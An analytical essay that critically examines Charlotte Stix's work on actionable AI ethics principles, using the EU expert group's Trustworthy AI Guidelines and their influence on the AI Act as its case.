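Stix wrote her main study of the expert group, "Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy" (2021), while she was its Coordinator. She disclosed this role and used no inside information, so the paper is an interested party's analysis of the public record. Omitting inside information protected the experts' private deliberations, but it also left out what a Coordinator could best have explained, such as who sorted the public's comments and which comments changed anyone's mind.

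### The Guidelines as a case study

By 2020 governments, companies and researchers had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, but Stix found few clear changes in government policy that could be traced to them. She wrote that it might be too early to judge, since most of the documents were less than two years old, but that principles of this kind might also have reached their limit. She wanted to improve how groups write them, so that the result would be what she called Actionable Principles, which a government can turn into laws, funding decisions, taxes or public education. She did not address what the principles should say.

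The Guidelines are her only case study. She chose them because they had already informed EU policy and because they rest on fundamental rights. She credits the process with three features:

- diverse voices, since the group included ethicists, lawyers, machine-learning researchers and trade unionists, and also heard from members of the Alliance;
- feedback during and after drafting, first on the draft and then on the assessment list;
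- "toolboxes" of methods for meeting the key requirements, both technical (such as testing) and non-technical (such as certification, regulation and more diverse hiring).

The feedback is the best supported of these. As Stix points out, most groups that write AI principles consult the public before drafting, if at all, and the experts did revise their text after the consultation. But she is too generous when she writes that stakeholders helped to "co-create an ethical framework" and that the group had "continuous engagement" with the Alliance. The experts kept every decision about the text, and she doesn't trace any change to a particular comment. She was more careful a year later. *Artificial intelligence by any other name* (Stix, 2022) says that the group did most of its work internally and shared its progress in meetings open to institutional observers.

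Her account of the trial also weakens the claim about diversity. Like DataEthics, she writes that the interviews about the assessment list were with "selected companies", and she adds that each took a day. As the group's Coordinator, she is unlikely to have been wrong about this, so the longest conversations in the process were apparently with businesses.

The toolboxes have the weakest link to policy because they mainly help organisations meet the requirements. The Commission later took the list of requirements itself from the Guidelines. That list was short and orderly, so it was easy to reuse with or without a toolbox.

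### From the case to a framework

Stix proposes a framework with three parts: a landscape assessment before drafting, participation by many kinds of stakeholders, and mechanisms to support implementation. Participation includes diverse membership and public feedback. For implementation, she includes the toolboxes and adds audit trails, adversarial testing by dedicated teams, and safe ways for employees to raise concerns.

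A landscape assessment surveys what the technology can do, what the public and policymakers understand about it, and what the law already covers. Stix's example starts from the principle that AI should not unduly influence human agency, which is too broad to legislate. An assessment might find that no technical tool catches all synthetic audio and video, and that the public knows too little about such material. It might also find that a Californian law makes online bots identify themselves but doesn't apply to everything an AI system produces. The drafters would then have a specific gap to fill.

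This is sensible advice, but it doesn't come from the EU case, since none of the three features she found there is a landscape assessment. She bases it partly on a failure in New York City, which set up a task force under a 2017 bill to review the city's use of automated decision systems. Critics found the task force's recommendations weak and blamed this partly on a lack of resources for surveying the field. Stix cites a shadow report in which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, urged that such groups have the power to obtain all the information they need, including existing laws and policies.

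The New York case supports a slightly different lesson from the one Stix draws. A task force that cannot get information from the city needs legal powers or a cooperative city government; scheduling an assessment first will not get it the information. She mentions authority and resources, but they deserve more weight than the assessment. She also calls the assessment necessary for actionability, though it would have been safer to call it useful, since the Guidelines, her example of success, were apparently produced without a formal one.

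### Three rounds of consultation

The most detailed part of the framework is her case for consulting the public before, during and after drafting.

Consultation before drafting is the usual method. A House of Lords committee, for example, based its 2018 AI report on evidence gathered this way. Stix sees two problems with relying on it alone. Respondents have to guess what the drafters will find useful, and the drafters have to ask good questions before they know the subject well. Broad questions produce generic answers, or so much material that the useful parts get lost. A landscape assessment would help the drafters ask narrower questions.

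A consultation during drafting gives people a text to criticise while its writers can still change it. Another round after publication can show why nobody is applying the principles, or which assumptions have gone out of date. Stix would prefer the drafters to use the answers to revise the document, not just to pass on lessons to the next group.

Her deeper reason for wanting so many people involved is that they use the same words for different things. She cites a survey in which over 81% of AI ethics documents had recommendations on safety and security, although people disagree about how much safety is enough. Technical researchers use legal terms about fairness but don't always mean what lawyers mean by them. Drafters can therefore seem to agree and discover only during implementation that they did not.

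The trial of the assessment list supports her here. Start-ups told the experts that some questions were unclear, which the people who wrote them could easily have missed. But consultation can expose a disagreement without settling it, as happened with the longer-term risks of AI, and she concedes that consensus may be impossible on many topics.

A bigger difficulty is that some groups, as Stix notes, cannot spend much time on submissions. With three rounds, they would have to respond three times, while a large company or trade association can assign staff to each round. Unless someone pays the smaller groups for their time, her method could worsen the imbalance between industry and civil society that she wants to correct.

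### Her response to the critics

Stix partly agrees with critics of the group's membership. She cites concerns that industry-friendly voices dominated and that there were too few ethicists, and writes that the balance between civil society and industry could have been better. She thinks the people AI is most likely to harm should have an "outsized say".

As a remedy, she proposes that the Commission hand-pick missing groups outside its public calls for applications, and she names the European Network Against Racism as one it could have chosen. The suggestion was fairly pointed, since she was then working for the expert group and DG CONNECT had made the original selection.

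Hand-picking members would have brought in some missing voices, but it would also have given the Commission more discretion, which it could have used to choose organisations it found agreeable. It would not have solved the problem of money, since members were unpaid. Under the group's consensus rule, a few more civil society members would not necessarily have saved the "red lines", but they could have made the removal harder or recorded a dissent.

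Stix takes no position on the critics' overall verdict. She lists the complaints about industry influence, red lines and weak enforcement, then says that her framework "makes no assumption about the relative value of existing criticism". This is reasonable in principle, since a good procedure can produce a disappointing text, but the complaint about red lines was about procedure. If industry members could remove the most concrete prohibitions before the public saw a draft, the process she recommends allowed it, and a study of that process's strengths should have dealt with this.

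Her reply on ethics washing is also incomplete. Stix acknowledges that members of the group made the accusation, but says such criticism is largely aimed at companies trying to avoid regulation, whereas her subject is governments. This distinction doesn't answer Metzinger, whose accusation was about a group that a public authority had convened and in which companies had a large share of the seats. A better answer is that the Commission later proposed binding rules.

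### The Guidelines' influence on the AI Act

Stix's argument depends on this influence, because the process is worth copying only if it influenced policy. In the 2021 paper, she said that the Guidelines had shaped Ursula von der Leyen's agenda as Commission President, and that the Commission had used the seven key requirements as the basis for legal obligations on "high-risk" AI in its White Paper of February 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after her paper appeared. In her 2022 article, Stix wrote that the Act's obligations "closely match" the seven requirements.

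The claim about von der Leyen is weaker than the claim about the law, which is also easier to check. Her 2019 programme promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within 100 days, but the promise did not mention the Guidelines.

| Key requirement | White Paper, 2020 | AI Act, duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |
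| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Data governance |
| Transparency | Information about the system | Instructions and information for deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly, through representative training data | Partly, through checks for bias in data |
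| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | None specific to this requirement |
| Accountability | Record-keeping | Technical documentation and logs |

"Closely match" is a fair description of five or six of the seven requirements. The Act treats fairness mainly as a matter of data quality, however, and leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

The evidence also goes beyond resemblance. In the White Paper, the Commission said that it had taken the group's Guidelines into account when it drew up its list. Recital 27 of the final Act names the expert group, repeats all seven requirements and says that they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. But a recital explains a law and creates no duties. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article that would have applied a version of these principles to all AI systems, but the final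 law does not include it.

Besides the Guidelines, the Act draws on EU product-safety and data-protection law, and Stix notes that its risk-based approach had a precedent in Germany's AI strategy.

The Act became law in 2024, and most of its high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. These are the duties that owe most to the Guidelines, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Their eventual effect is also uncertain. According to *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a chapter in a handbook that Smuha edited, the Act "may deliver far less than it promises".

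The Guidelines influenced the law, but the drafting procedure may not have been the reason. The Commission was planning an ethical and legal framework before the group existed, and it later wrote both the White Paper and the proposed Act. An institution is more likely to use advice it requested for a purpose it already had.

One case cannot separate these explanations. Stix mentions that Australia and New Zealand also consulted the public on drafts of their AI principles, but she doesn't examine whether those principles had more effect than others. Her 2022 article contains evidence that sponsorship matters. When the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trustworthy AI in 2021, they referred to the recommendations of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rather than to the Guidelines. More than 35 countries, including the United States, had signed the OECD text.

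The procedure probably helped. The Commission was free to ignore the Guidelines, and a list that had survived public criticism was easier to defend than one written entirely in private. Separating law from ethics, after complaints in the consultation, also made the text clearer. But the Commission's sponsorship better explains why the requirements became law.

### How her views changed

Before she became Coordinator, Stix was more doubtful about the Alliance. In her March 2019 survey, she called it a "leading attempt" at dialogue across European society, but warned that its large membership might make it hard to manage, "dilute reasonable voices" and reduce its impact. In the 2021 paper, she presents the forum's 4,000 members only as a strength, and she never explains the change.

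In the same survey, Stix called the draft Guidelines the clearest sign of the EU's ambition to lead in "ethical AI", though she noted that they were not an official Commission document.

Her slides for a 2019 talk in Vienna, *Europe's pathway to AI governance*, are more promotional and contain no criticism of the Alliance or the expert group. Stix put both bodies under the heading "collaboration and inclusion" and ended with "Collaboration and not competition". She used the draft's two-part definition of Trustworthy AI and listed seven of its ten requirements, which are not the same as the seven in the final version.

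In her 2022 article, Stix still praised the EU as the only government actor to have defined its preferred kind of AI through clear, verifiable requirements, but she now thought "trustworthy" was a poor word for AI that met them. She argued that people do not normally call an aeroplane trustworthy; they rely on tests, and trust the people and institutions responsible for them. Calling an AI system trustworthy, in her view, makes it sound like a person with hidden intentions and may encourage people to accept it without asking for evidence.

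Respondents to the 2018–2019 consultation had made much the same objection. Stix criticises the name rather than the group's work, which she thinks was aimed at systems that function as intended, obey the law and are robust. One piece of her evidence is doubtful. She says that even some of the experts found the term unclear, and quotes ALLAI, an organisation founded by three of them. But the quoted passage is about measuring people's trustworthiness, in the AI Act's proposed rules on social scoring, and in the same passage ALLAI says that it likes the term.

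She had also moved closer to the critics on ethics washing. No law controls what a company may call "trustworthy AI", and she warned that firms could use the phrase to reassure customers about systems that met none of the requirements. Governments had also diluted its meaning, as when G20 ministers adopted it in 2019 without defining it. She half-seriously suggested writing "trustworthy AI™" when referring to the original meaning.

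Stix reviewed American policy documents and found that the phrase became common only after the expert group published its draft in December 2018, though she admits that the United States may have arrived at it independently. Even if the Americans did borrow the phrase, they often didn't adopt the requirements that went with it. She concluded that the EU's influence abroad had been "only in description and not in content", a much smaller success than she claimed within the EU. The article's declaration of interests lists none. Stix had left the group two years before she submitted the article, but readers would have benefited from knowing that she had worked there.

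Her handbook chapter from the same year, *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future* (Stix, 2022), is more favourable to the EU and presents European policy as a "third way" between the United States and China. According to its abstract, the EU has taken a "coherent and comprehensive approach", with a series of documents and policy tools leading up to its attempt to regulate AI. If that is right, it supports the explanation from sponsorship, because the Guidelines would have been one step in a plan the Commission was already following.

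In April 2023, Stix completed a doctoral thesis on AI governance in the EU and beyond, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Supervised Work*. At Apollo Research, she co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about how to govern AI systems that companies use internally.
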